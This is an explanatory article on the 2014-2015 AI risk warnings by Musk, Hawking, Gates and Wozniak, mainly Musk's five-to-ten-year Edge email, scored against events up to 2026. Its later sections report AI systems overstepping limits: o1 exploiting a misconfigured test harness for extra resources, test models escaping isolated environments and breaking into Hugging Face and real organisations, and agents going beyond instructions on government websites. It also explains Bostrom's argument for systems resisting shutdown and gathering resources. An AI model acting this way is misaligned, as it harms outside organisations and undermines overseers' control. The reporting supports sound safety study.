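# Dated warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, 2014 and 2015

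## What could AI do in 2014, and who began to warn about it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or playing chess. In 2014 and 2015, several people who had become famous for other work warned in public that AI could endanger humanity. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Most of the warnings didn't say when the danger would come, but in November 2014 Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" five years away, ten at most. Both periods have now passed, so readers can compare what he and the others said with what happened.

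*Narrow AI* is a system built for one kind of task, such as a chess program that cannot filter spam. *Human-level AI* could do most intellectual work about as well as a person, so one system might both prepare a company's accounts and draft a contract. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they define it in different ways. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, for example a machine that could out-argue the best lawyers and out-invent the best engineers. *Self-improvement* is AI redesigning itself or building its successors, possibly at an accelerating rate. For example, a program might find a better way to learn, and the improved version might then find a better one still. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, such as from a large enough asteroid, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's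 future. The term does not cover a war from which the survivors could rebuild.

### The state of the field

Every AI system in 2014 was narrow, but some were improving very fast. The clearest record comes from an annual image-recognition contest that began in 2010. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs, sorted by people into 1,000 categories, then ran it on new photographs. The program made five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error if the right category was not among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, gives the winning error rate in 2010 as 28.2%. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 16.4%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

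The Toronto team used deep learning. A deep learning program passes an image through many layers of simple computing units and adjusts the connections between them, example by example, until it produces the right answers. It learns which features of a picture matter, whereas earlier programs relied on features that engineers designed by hand. Within two years almost every team in the contest had switched to deep learning, and in 2014 Google won with an error rate of 6.7%. A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the 2015 winner got 3.57% wrong.

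These figures slightly overstate the programs' abilities. Accuracy was as low as 59% for the hardest categories, which included everyday objects such as hooks and water bottles, even when the organisers took the best result from any team for each category. On the harder task of finding and labelling all the objects in a picture, the best entry of 2014 scored 43.9 out of 100.

The British company DeepMind came closer to generality. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home video console, by looking at the screen, without being given the rules. It received the last four frames, in grey and at low resolution, along with changes in the score, and estimated how many points would eventually follow from each available joystick move. At first it moved at random. Over the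 first million frames it increasingly chose the move with the highest estimate, though it still made one move in ten at random to keep exploring. As it played, it drew past moves from a large memory and corrected its estimates, valuing each move at the points it won immediately plus the slightly discounted value of the best move available afterwards.

DeepMind ran this design on seven games without altering it. It beat all earlier learning programs on six of them and a human expert on three. That is a long way from mastering the console, and the approach failed on some Atari games for years; *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 games to 2020. But people were impressed that a single recipe worked for games as different as Pong and Space Invaders. On 27 January 2014, Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, reportedly for between $400 million and $500 million, as the news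 agency AFP wrote in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). On its one-page website at the time, DeepMind said it was building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms".

AI was far behind in language. No system in 2014 could hold a general conversation or write working software from a plain description. City AM's *Stephen Hawking* did report that in June 2014 a program became the first to pass the Turing test, which it described as making 30% of human judges believe they were talking to a person. But the program, Eugene Goostman, could only pose as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges an excuse for its gaps and evasions. Gates's expectations are a better gauge of the period. In January 2015, the Latin Post (2015) quoted him as still expecting computers to become "very good" at vision, speech understanding and translation within ten years.

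### Bostrom's argument

Much of the reasoning behind the warnings came from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom imagines a system that is extremely good at reaching whatever goal it is given. Suppose its makers want paperclips, an example he had used since 2003. Almost any plan for making paperclips goes better with more money, energy and computing power, and a machine that has been switched off makes no paperclips. The system therefore gains from acquiring resources and preventing people from stopping it. The same would be true if the goal were to cure a disease or prove a theorem. Such a system could harm people without malice. Hawking later compared this to flooding an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, which requires no hatred of ants, in answers collected in the World Economic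 Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015). Giving the system a kindly goal is only a partial remedy, because its makers may fail to specify what they have in mind. In an example that The Fiscal Times retold, a system with the task of making people smile finds it more efficient to paralyse their faces into a grin. Bostrom also thought that human-level AI might quickly lead to superintelligence, after which it could be too late to correct such a mistake. His argument does not depend on when such a system arrives, so any date for the danger had to come from another source.

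### The people who warned

The idea was older than 2014, but that year famous people began to voice it. The mathematician Irving Good had written in 1965 that machines of superhuman intelligence could go on improving their own design. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and existential risk and found the first in 2007. She credits the 2012 founding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies, with bringing the subject to the press's attention.

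Hawking warned first, in an opinion article he and three other scientists published in The Independent on 1 May 2014. The article, *Stephen Hawking*, was prompted by a new Hollywood film about AI. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and they complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the risks. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, so this first warning came partly from within the field.

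Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge who encountered AI mainly as a user. Motor neurone disease had left him unable to speak, and by late 2014 he was using a new communication system from Intel, with software from the British firm SwiftKey that learned how he expressed himself and suggested the next word. A question about this system prompted his best-known warning, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He also sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, as its president noted in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

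Hawking's statements about when AI would become dangerous varied. He told the comedian John Oliver in Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview* that the danger lay "in the not-too-distant future". Salon's *Stephen Hawking explains to John Oliver why he’s wary of artificial intelligence* (2014) dates the broadcast to 15 June 2014. Eleven months later, he told a conference in London that it could be up to a century away, according to Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015). In October 2015, he advised people not to trust anyone who claimed to know the timing, in Quartz's *Robots aren’t just taking our jobs, they’re making society more unequal*.

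Musk ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He had a closer view of AI than Hawking because he was an early investor in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious. According to Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, he told the television channel CNBC on 17 June 2014 that he had invested to "keep an eye on what's going on", not for the return. An investor may learn things about a young company that the public does not, but that alone does not qualify him to judge the research. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* connects Musk's worry with his reading of Bostrom's book and another by the documentary maker James Barrat. On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

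An audience member at MIT asked Musk about AI on 24 October 2014, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Musk guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon that the summoner wrongly expects to control. In a passage reproduced by CSER, the Cambridge centre, he also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He did not say when he expected the danger, but three weeks later he gave the five-to-ten-year figure in a comment on the website Edge.

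Gates joined in on 28 January 2015, when he said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he agreed with Musk. He had spent his career in software and was working with Microsoft on a "Personal Agent", a program that would remember everything for its users and help them decide what deserved their attention. He also told the Reddit audience that he would probably have become an AI researcher if Microsoft had failed.

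Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple and designed its first computers, had no such connection. On 23 March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that "the future is scary and very bad for people", as quoted by Quartz, and wondered whether humans would end up as gods, family pets or ants underfoot. *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'* (Entis, 2015) quotes a blunter line from the same interview: "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question." Wozniak named no year, but he said he had come round to the views of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil forecast that machines would overtake humans in 30 years, according to a report in the Brazilian newspaper *O Globo* that the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2015) republished. Wozniak saw one possible obstacle, that computer chips might stop getting faster once their parts had shrunk to the size of an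 atom.

Wozniak soon changed his mind. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reported that he said in a June talk in Texas that machines would need "hundreds of years" before they could take charge. He had got over his fear because he thought they would then look after people as part of nature. In a later interview, Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*, he doubted that faster chips would ever make machines think like a person. His timescale had moved from about thirty years to several centuries between March and June 2015, and nothing in AI research had changed enough to account for it.

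The table lists the main warnings in order, including two open letters of 2015. One called for research into making AI safe and beneficial. The other concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Eight of the thirteen entries give no date. Only two give a number of years, and of those only Musk's is short enough to have ended by December 2026.

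| When | Who | Where | Date given for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek | Article in The Independent | None |
| 15 June 2014 | Hawking | HBO, Last Week Tonight | "Not-too-distant future" |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk | CNBC interview | None |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk | Twitter | None |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk | Public event at MIT | None |
| November 2014 | Musk | Comment on Edge | Five years, ten at most |
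| 2 December 2014 | Hawking | BBC interview | None |
| 12 January 2015 | Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers | Open letter on AI research | None |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates | Reddit | A few decades after machines take over many jobs |
| 23 March 2015 | Wozniak | *Australian Financial Review* | None of his own |
| May 2015 | Hawking | Zeitgeist conference, London | Within 100 years, for computers overtaking humans |
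| July 2015 | Over 1,000 signatories, Hawking among them | Open letter on autonomous weapons | "Years, not decades", for the weapons to become feasible |
| 8 October 2015 | Hawking | Reddit | None |

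## What did Elon Musk say would happen within five to ten years?

Musk gave the five-to-ten-year timeframe in a short email that he did not mean to publish. On 14 November 2014, Edge, a website where scientists and technologists debate ideas, published *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of machines taking over had become a kind of religious belief, and he named Musk and Hawking as admired people who had recently stirred it up. Edge's founder, John Brockman, invited replies of up to 500 words, and one from Musk appeared briefly at the bottom of the page before disappearing. Musk is not among the eighteen respondents Edge now lists.

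The words survive because a visitor took a screenshot and posted it on Reddit, according to *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us in the next five years* (Benson, 2014). Some early readers doubted that Musk had written them. On LessWrong, a forum whose members had argued about AI risk for years, one participant in the discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes* guessed that a crank had written to Edge under his name, partly because "10 years at most" sounded overconfident for him. Musk's representatives soon confirmed to the technology site Re/code that he had emailed the remarks to Brockman, but said he had not intended them for publication and planned a longer blog post, as Bednar reported for the website redOrbit. Mashable received the same confirmation, according to *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* (Langley).

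Readers cannot post on Edge, as Nieman Reports notes, and Benson reported that Brockman took Musk's comment down. Many reports nevertheless said that Musk posted the comment and then deleted it. Business Insider wrote that it disappeared minutes after he posted it, and Samin wrote in *He Thinks Killer Robots Are Coming By 2019* that he used a "verified account". The mistake matters a little because several people on LessWrong took the deletion as a sign that Musk had reconsidered what he wrote.

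The longer post seems never to have appeared. The website Emerj's catalogue of Musk's statements on AI from April 2014 to February 2017 lists interviews, talks and tweets, but no essay. The catalogue is incomplete, since it omits the Edge comment, but an essay would have been much harder to miss than a comment that was online so briefly.

### What he wrote

Two versions of the email are in circulation, with the same words about five and ten years. The longer one, in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, opens with the pace of progress in "artificial general intelligence" and includes a sentence in which Musk calls himself "normally super pro technology". The shorter one, on LessWrong and in Business Insider, says "artificial intelligence" in the opening and lacks that sentence. The longer version is probably closer to the original, because Benson and Langley both quote the sentence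 and a copyist is more likely to drop a sentence than to invent one.

Musk began by calling progress "incredibly fast" and added in parentheses that he did not mean narrow AI. This is puzzling, since every working system in 2014 was narrow. He presumably had in mind attempts at generality such as DeepMind's Atari program, which learned several games with one design. People on LessWrong disagreed about whether such work counted as general AI. One, who had a technical background in AI, firmly classed DeepMind's work as narrow. Another thought its programs were general in the sense that mattered, the range of problems they could learn to solve.

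The parenthesis also belongs to the sentence about speed, and Musk didn't repeat it when he came to the danger, so people could argue about whether harm from a narrow system would count. One LessWrong participant would have counted a program that helped black-market chemists invent drugs faster than regulators could ban them, or bots that eliminated a tenth of all jobs. Someone replied that these are ordinary problems for policymakers, and that Musk was worried about software beyond its makers' control. That seems right, since the email ends with that worry.

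Musk added that readers could have no idea how fast AI was advancing without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind". He had been exposed to DeepMind for about two years, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis had helped prompt his worry about AI. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that the two men met at a conference in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

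At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and a friend tried to raise the money to stop the deal and spent an hour on a video call trying to talk Hassabis out of it, but failed. Google's co-founder Larry Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, and Musk thought it was worthless. He also followed the field by investing, in March 2014, in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that hoped to build a computer that thinks like a person.

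An investor like Musk can watch demonstrations before the public does and ask the founders what they expect, which gives him some useful information. One LessWrong participant pointed out that Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, expected human-level AI sooner than most people did. But DeepMind published much of its important work, including the Atari program and, in October 2014, the neural Turing machine, a network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory. By the time of the email, Google had owned the company for most of a year, and it is unclear how much of its unpublished research Musk still saw. Outsiders could not check whether he knew of something more alarming.

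Musk described the pace of AI progress as "close to exponential". A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as savings do at compound interest. Musk did not say which quantity he meant. People on LessWrong suggested the number of researchers or conferences, the depth of citations between papers, and how much new methods sped up a task, but they did not agree on any of these.

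Even with a good measure of AI's ability, no one could have worked out when it would become dangerous. If that ability doubled every year, it would reach 32 times its 2014 level after five years and 1,024 times after ten, but nobody knew how far away the dangerous level was. Lanier had already objected, in the talk Musk was replying to, that people who know they are accelerating can't conclude that they will arrive soon if they don't know the ground ahead. In the image-recognition contest, for example, the winning error rate fell by about 30% a year on average between 2010 and 2014, but no one could have worked out from this when a machine would be able to run a company.

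"The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," Musk wrote, "10 years at most." He must have sent the email within a few days of Lanier's talk, because Benson reported on 17 November that Brockman had removed it. The five years therefore ended in mid-November 2019 and the ten years in mid-November 2024.

Musk said that he was not "crying wolf about something I don't understand", and that he had never raised the issue until recent months. That is roughly true of his public statements. The earliest in Emerj's catalogue is from April 2014, a joking exchange about a SpaceX computer cluster named after Cyberdyne Systems, the company that creates the killer machines in the *Terminator* films. He had raised the issue earlier in private. Isaacson describes Musk and Page arguing heatedly at Musk's birthday party in 2013 over whether it would matter if machines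 replaced people.

At the end of the email, Musk credited the leading AI companies with taking "great steps to ensure safety". He wrote that they recognised the danger but believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones "from escaping into the Internet". He thought this remained to be seen. In such an escape, a program would copy itself from its makers' computers to machines elsewhere, so switching off the original would no longer stop it. This is the best clue to what he feared, but he attached no date to it, and it is unclear whether the five and ten years in the earlier sentence apply.

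### His other remarks of the time

Musk's public remarks in 2014 were also mostly about superintelligence. He posted his tweet comparing AI with nuclear weapons at 10:33 pm on 2 August, according to The New York Times (2018), though other records have 3 August, presumably because of time zones. In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then loads the main system.

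On 6 October he told a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco that hardly anyone realised how quickly AI was advancing. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported his example, a spam filter that keeps improving itself until it concludes that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people. This is Bostrom's paperclip argument applied to a spam filter. Musk thought moving to Mars would not help, because the catastrophe would probably follow. Later that month at MIT, according to Live Science, he said that HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind.

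He gave no date on any of these occasions, and he was much vaguer when he next spoke about timing. In January 2015 a Reddit user asked him whether the technological singularity, the point at which machines outgrow human control, was just hype. He answered, "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned" (TheBlaze, 2015). That is consistent with five to ten years, but someone who firmly expected superintelligence by 2019 is unlikely to have put it so mildly.

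Musk met President Obama in May 2015 to explain the risk from AI. In court in 2026, in his case against Sam Altman of OpenAI, he conceded that AI at the time "was not good enough to seem scary smart", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His warning had rested on the speed of progress, which is harder to show to a president than a machine that already does something alarming. He was still using a ten-year horizon in July 2026, when he forecast in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time.

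### Three readings

The sentence with the dates is too vague to check. It has at least three precise readings, and each would require something different to have happened by November 2019, or November 2024 at the latest.

On the *catastrophe reading*, an AI system does grave harm within five to ten years, such as killing thousands of people or cutting off a country's electricity. The phrase "something seriously dangerous happening" favours this reading, because "happening" describes an event.

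On the *capability reading*, AI becomes able to do such harm within the period, whether or not it ever does. This reading depends on the word "risk". A town below a cracked dam is at risk even if engineers repair the dam before any water comes through.

The *arrival reading* is that human-level AI or superintelligence would exist by the deadline. Musk did not write this, but he had just set narrow AI aside and went on to discuss superintelligences. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's argument would also regard the arrival of such a system as the dangerous moment. The title of the LessWrong discussion, which includes the words "AGI Timeframes", reflects this reading. But the opening post pointed out that Musk might have meant something much smaller, on a scale from the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid automated trading, to a machine that turns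 the universe into paperclips.

All three are possible because Musk gave a time for a *risk*. When a surgeon tells a patient that the risk of infection is in the first ten days, the patient learns when an infection would occur, but not whether the chance is 1% or 50%. The surgeon could also be right even if the patient stays healthy. Musk's "at most" limits how long the world would have to wait for the danger, but does not indicate how likely the harm would be.

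So two people could have agreed with his sentence while disagreeing widely about how likely a catastrophe was. Suppose one put the chance of a catastrophe by November 2024 at 5% and the other at 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would count heavily against the second person, who had given that outcome a 5% chance, but hardly at all against the first, who had given it a 95% chance.

The capability reading is the easiest of the three to satisfy. It comes true if AI causes a catastrophe, because AI must then have been able to cause one. It also comes true if superintelligence arrives, provided that Bostrom is right about how dangerous that would be. And it can come true when neither has happened. This gives Musk's admirers a motive to choose it after the fact, just as his critics have a motive to insist on the catastrophe reading.

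The capability reading also fits Musk's words best, on balance, as long as the AI in question is not narrow. He wrote of a risk, and that year he asked for care and some regulatory oversight, which would be pointless if a disaster were certain. The arrival reading comes second because of the email's ending. Even the capability reading is vague on one point, since Musk never said how much harm counts as "seriously dangerous".

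### What the headlines made of it

Most people learned of the email through headlines, and the headline writers usually chose one reading and made it sound more definite. Musk had not mentioned robots or killing, but both appeared in headlines within days. A *Daily Mail* headline, which someone copied into the LessWrong discussion, had him claiming that robots "could kill us all in FIVE YEARS". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* and Reese's *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019* were closer to his wording, but both still changed what he had said.

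| Source | Claim in the headline | Change from Musk's words |
|---|---|---|
| Benson | Robots "could turn on us" in the next five years | Robots added, ten-year limit dropped |
| Langley | Technology "could kill us in five years" | Deaths added, ten-year limit dropped |
| Business Insider | Killer robots "will be here within five years" | Robots added, risk turned into certainty, ten-year limit dropped |
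| Samin | Killer robots "are coming by 2019" | The same changes, with a calendar year |
| IBTimes UK | "Seriously dangerous" AI in five years | A dangerous event turned into a dangerous kind of AI, ten-year limit dropped |
| Bednar | A "catastrophic AI event will occur within 10 years" | Risk turned into certainty |
| Reese | AI "would be 'seriously dangerous' by 2019" | Risk turned into certainty, ten-year limit dropped |

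Six of the seven headlines left out the ten years. A reader who knew only those headlines would have judged the prediction in November 2019, with half of Musk's period still to run. Someone on LessWrong later wrote that the prediction had "happily" been wrong, and another participant pointed out that the ten years had not yet passed.

The change from a risk to a certainty was worse. Bednar's first sentence puts the risk "as little as five years away", which is fair to Musk, but the headline presents a catastrophe as certain.

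Musk is partly responsible for the association between his warnings and killer robots. He brought up *The Terminator* on CNBC in June 2014 when he talked about "scary outcomes", according to Fortune (2017). In September 2015 he tried to correct that picture in an interview with CNN Money, which is included in Emerj's catalogue. He said a robot that walked and talked like a person would be obvious to everyone. He was worried about a bank of servers in a dark vault, far more intelligent than any human and connected to every camera and microphone on the network. Business Insider had already covered his milder answer on Reddit, under a headline saying that robots weren't going to kill us all "just yet". The headline made him seem to be retreating from a claim about killer robots, but that claim had come from the site's own headline two months before.

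## Did something seriously dangerous happen by 2019 or 2024?

For Musk to be right, by November 2019 or November 2024 AI had to have done grave harm (the catastrophe reading), become able to do it (the capability reading) or reached human level (the arrival reading). Anyone scoring the claim also has to choose a threshold for "seriously dangerous". Musk was comparing AI with nuclear weapons that year, so a single road accident would be too small to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, has a threshold of about the right size. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

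### November 2019

The best-known general system at the first deadline was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full that month. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a large body of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), after training on 40 gigabytes of internet text it could write coherent paragraphs. It could also answer questions, translate and summarise at a "rudimentary" level without having been trained for those tasks. In that respect it was more general than DeepMind's Atari program, which had to learn each game separately.

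OpenAI initially withheld the full model for fear of malicious use. Over nine months it released larger and larger versions while outside groups looked for problems. Researchers at Cornell University found that people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. But by the time it released the last version, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some talk of using the model for spam and phishing. Easily produced propaganda is harmful, but far less so than an event that kills thousands of people.

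DeepMind, the company Musk had pointed to, was still best known for games. In October 2019 it announced that its AlphaStar program ranked above 99.8% of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II, but AlphaStar could do nothing else. The AI that most people used was much worse. Reese, writing shortly before the deadline, complained that his airline's phone system could hardly tell an "A" from an "H" or an "8" when he read out his frequent-flier number. In 2019 Musk's warning was far from true on both the capability and arrival readings.

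But AI had played a part in deaths by then. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, adopted its report on 19 November 2019, within days of Musk's first deadline. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When the system determined that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to leave emergencies to the human operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator looked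 up from her phone about a second before the impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or at least make it less severe.

Musk had set narrow AI aside, and this system was narrow, since it only drove a car along mapped routes. Its narrowness helped to cause the death. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers, though any adult driver knows that people cross roads away from the crossings. Musk was afraid of a machine too capable for its makers to control, but Herzberg died because this one was not capable enough and the person who was supposed to take over was not watching.

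The other harms of the period also involved narrow programs. From 2016, people died in Teslas running on Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company. The largest harm blamed on AI in those years is probably the killing of thousands of Rohingya in Myanmar in 2017. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's ranking algorithms had spread hatred of the Rohingya beforehand. If that is right, a narrow program contributed to a catastrophe that passes OpenAI's threshold. But soldiers did the killing, and a program that ranks posts by how strongly users will react to them has little in common with the "digital superintelligences" of Musk's email.

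### November 2024

By the second deadline, in November 2024, a single program could draft a contract, explain a theorem and write working software, but it still fell well short of human-level AI. That month, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the leading models solved less than 2% of them. The models also could not work alone for long. In March 2025, the evaluator METR estimated that the best model succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour.

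Someone in the 2014 LessWrong discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes* proposed a bet that treated Musk's warning as a prediction that human-level AI would arrive within ten years. Musk would get $100 immediately and owe a "squillion" dollars if it didn't arrive by then, a bet he would have lost. He would be paid first so that he could enjoy the money even if superintelligent machines later made it worthless.

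The capability reading is harder to score. By 2024 AI companies were testing models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks and acting on their own. They published the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's strongest model at the deadline was o1, released in a preview version in September. Its system card used a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI rated o1 medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also rated the model medium for persuasion, but low for cyberattacks and for acting autonomously.

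That system card describes a hacking test that looks more significant now than it did then. The computer the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and got the answer that way. OpenAI considered this harmless but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible, which is the behaviour Bostrom's argument predicts.

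Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, reached a similar judgement about its Claude models. It must move a model to a higher level of safeguards unless it can show that the model is well short of giving dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic later wrote that every Claude model was on the ordinary level at the deadline. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out three months after the deadline, did not need stronger safeguards either.

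In January 2025, about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence prepared for some thirty governments. Their most worrying finding came from a test in which reviewers preferred the plans of OpenAI's o1 model for producing a biological threat to plans by experts with doctorates 72% of the time. Someone would still have to obtain the materials and do skilled laboratory work to turn such a plan into a weapon. The experts also reported a broad consensus that existing AI systems were not capable of escaping human control, which was the danger Musk's email was about.

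At the deadline, general AI could help an expert who already wanted to do harm, but it could not do great harm alone. The prediction therefore probably fails when read as a claim about AI's capabilities. It fails by a wide margin for a system beyond its makers' control, but only narrowly for biological weapons. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

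If the warning meant a catastrophe, it was also wrong, though chatbots had begun to be linked to deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that one of the chatbots had drawn her fourteen-year-old son into an intense relationship and contributed to his suicide that February. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no jury decided what part the chatbot had played. Other families have since brought similar cases.

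These deaths are harder to discount than Herzberg's, because a chatbot that can talk about anything is not narrow in the way a driving system is. If the allegations are right, someone who took a single death as "seriously dangerous" could judge the catastrophe reading true in 2024. But Musk was talking about a threat on the scale of nuclear war, and nothing on that scale had happened.

### The two years after the deadline

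The measurements soon got worse. In May 2025, six months after the deadline, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the next level of safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them. Separate programs now monitored users' requests and the model's answers as they appeared, and blocked those that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic also added more than a hundred security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One of these limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. Because the weights are so large, a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. The limit is aimed at human thieves, but it would also obstruct a model that tried to copy itself out.

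Anthropic took these steps as a precaution and had not determined whether Opus 4 really needed them. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the agent as "High" in biology, a level that requires safeguards before release, though it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. A precaution is weaker evidence than a demonstration, because it may show only that the company is unsure. Still, by the summer of 2025 neither company was willing to rule out this level of danger, as both had been at the end of 2024.

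In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. The models available at the November 2024 deadline were weaker, so this is further evidence against the capability reading, at least for harm that no human intends.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first large cyberattack run mostly by AI. It said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a handful of decisions. A year earlier, the best models had been poor at such attacks. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, which slowed the attackers. People had chosen the targets, so this was human misuse, not the loss of control that Musk feared.

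In July 2026 AI models attacked outside organisations without anyone intending it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models in a test had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. PBS reported that OpenAI called it a "significant security incident". Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real organisations.

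A charitable explanation is that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript of one incident to add stronger signs that the target was real. One of its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. More reassuringly, the models never tried to do anything except solve the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. None of them hid what it had done or worked with other agents. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

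On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added a second cause for concern, preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

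OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Press reports differ about the reason. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) connects the pause with OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer, because the company announced the pause a few hours after disclosing those cases on 25 September. But training had already stopped five days earlier, so the research model is the more likely cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company now isolates models during research.

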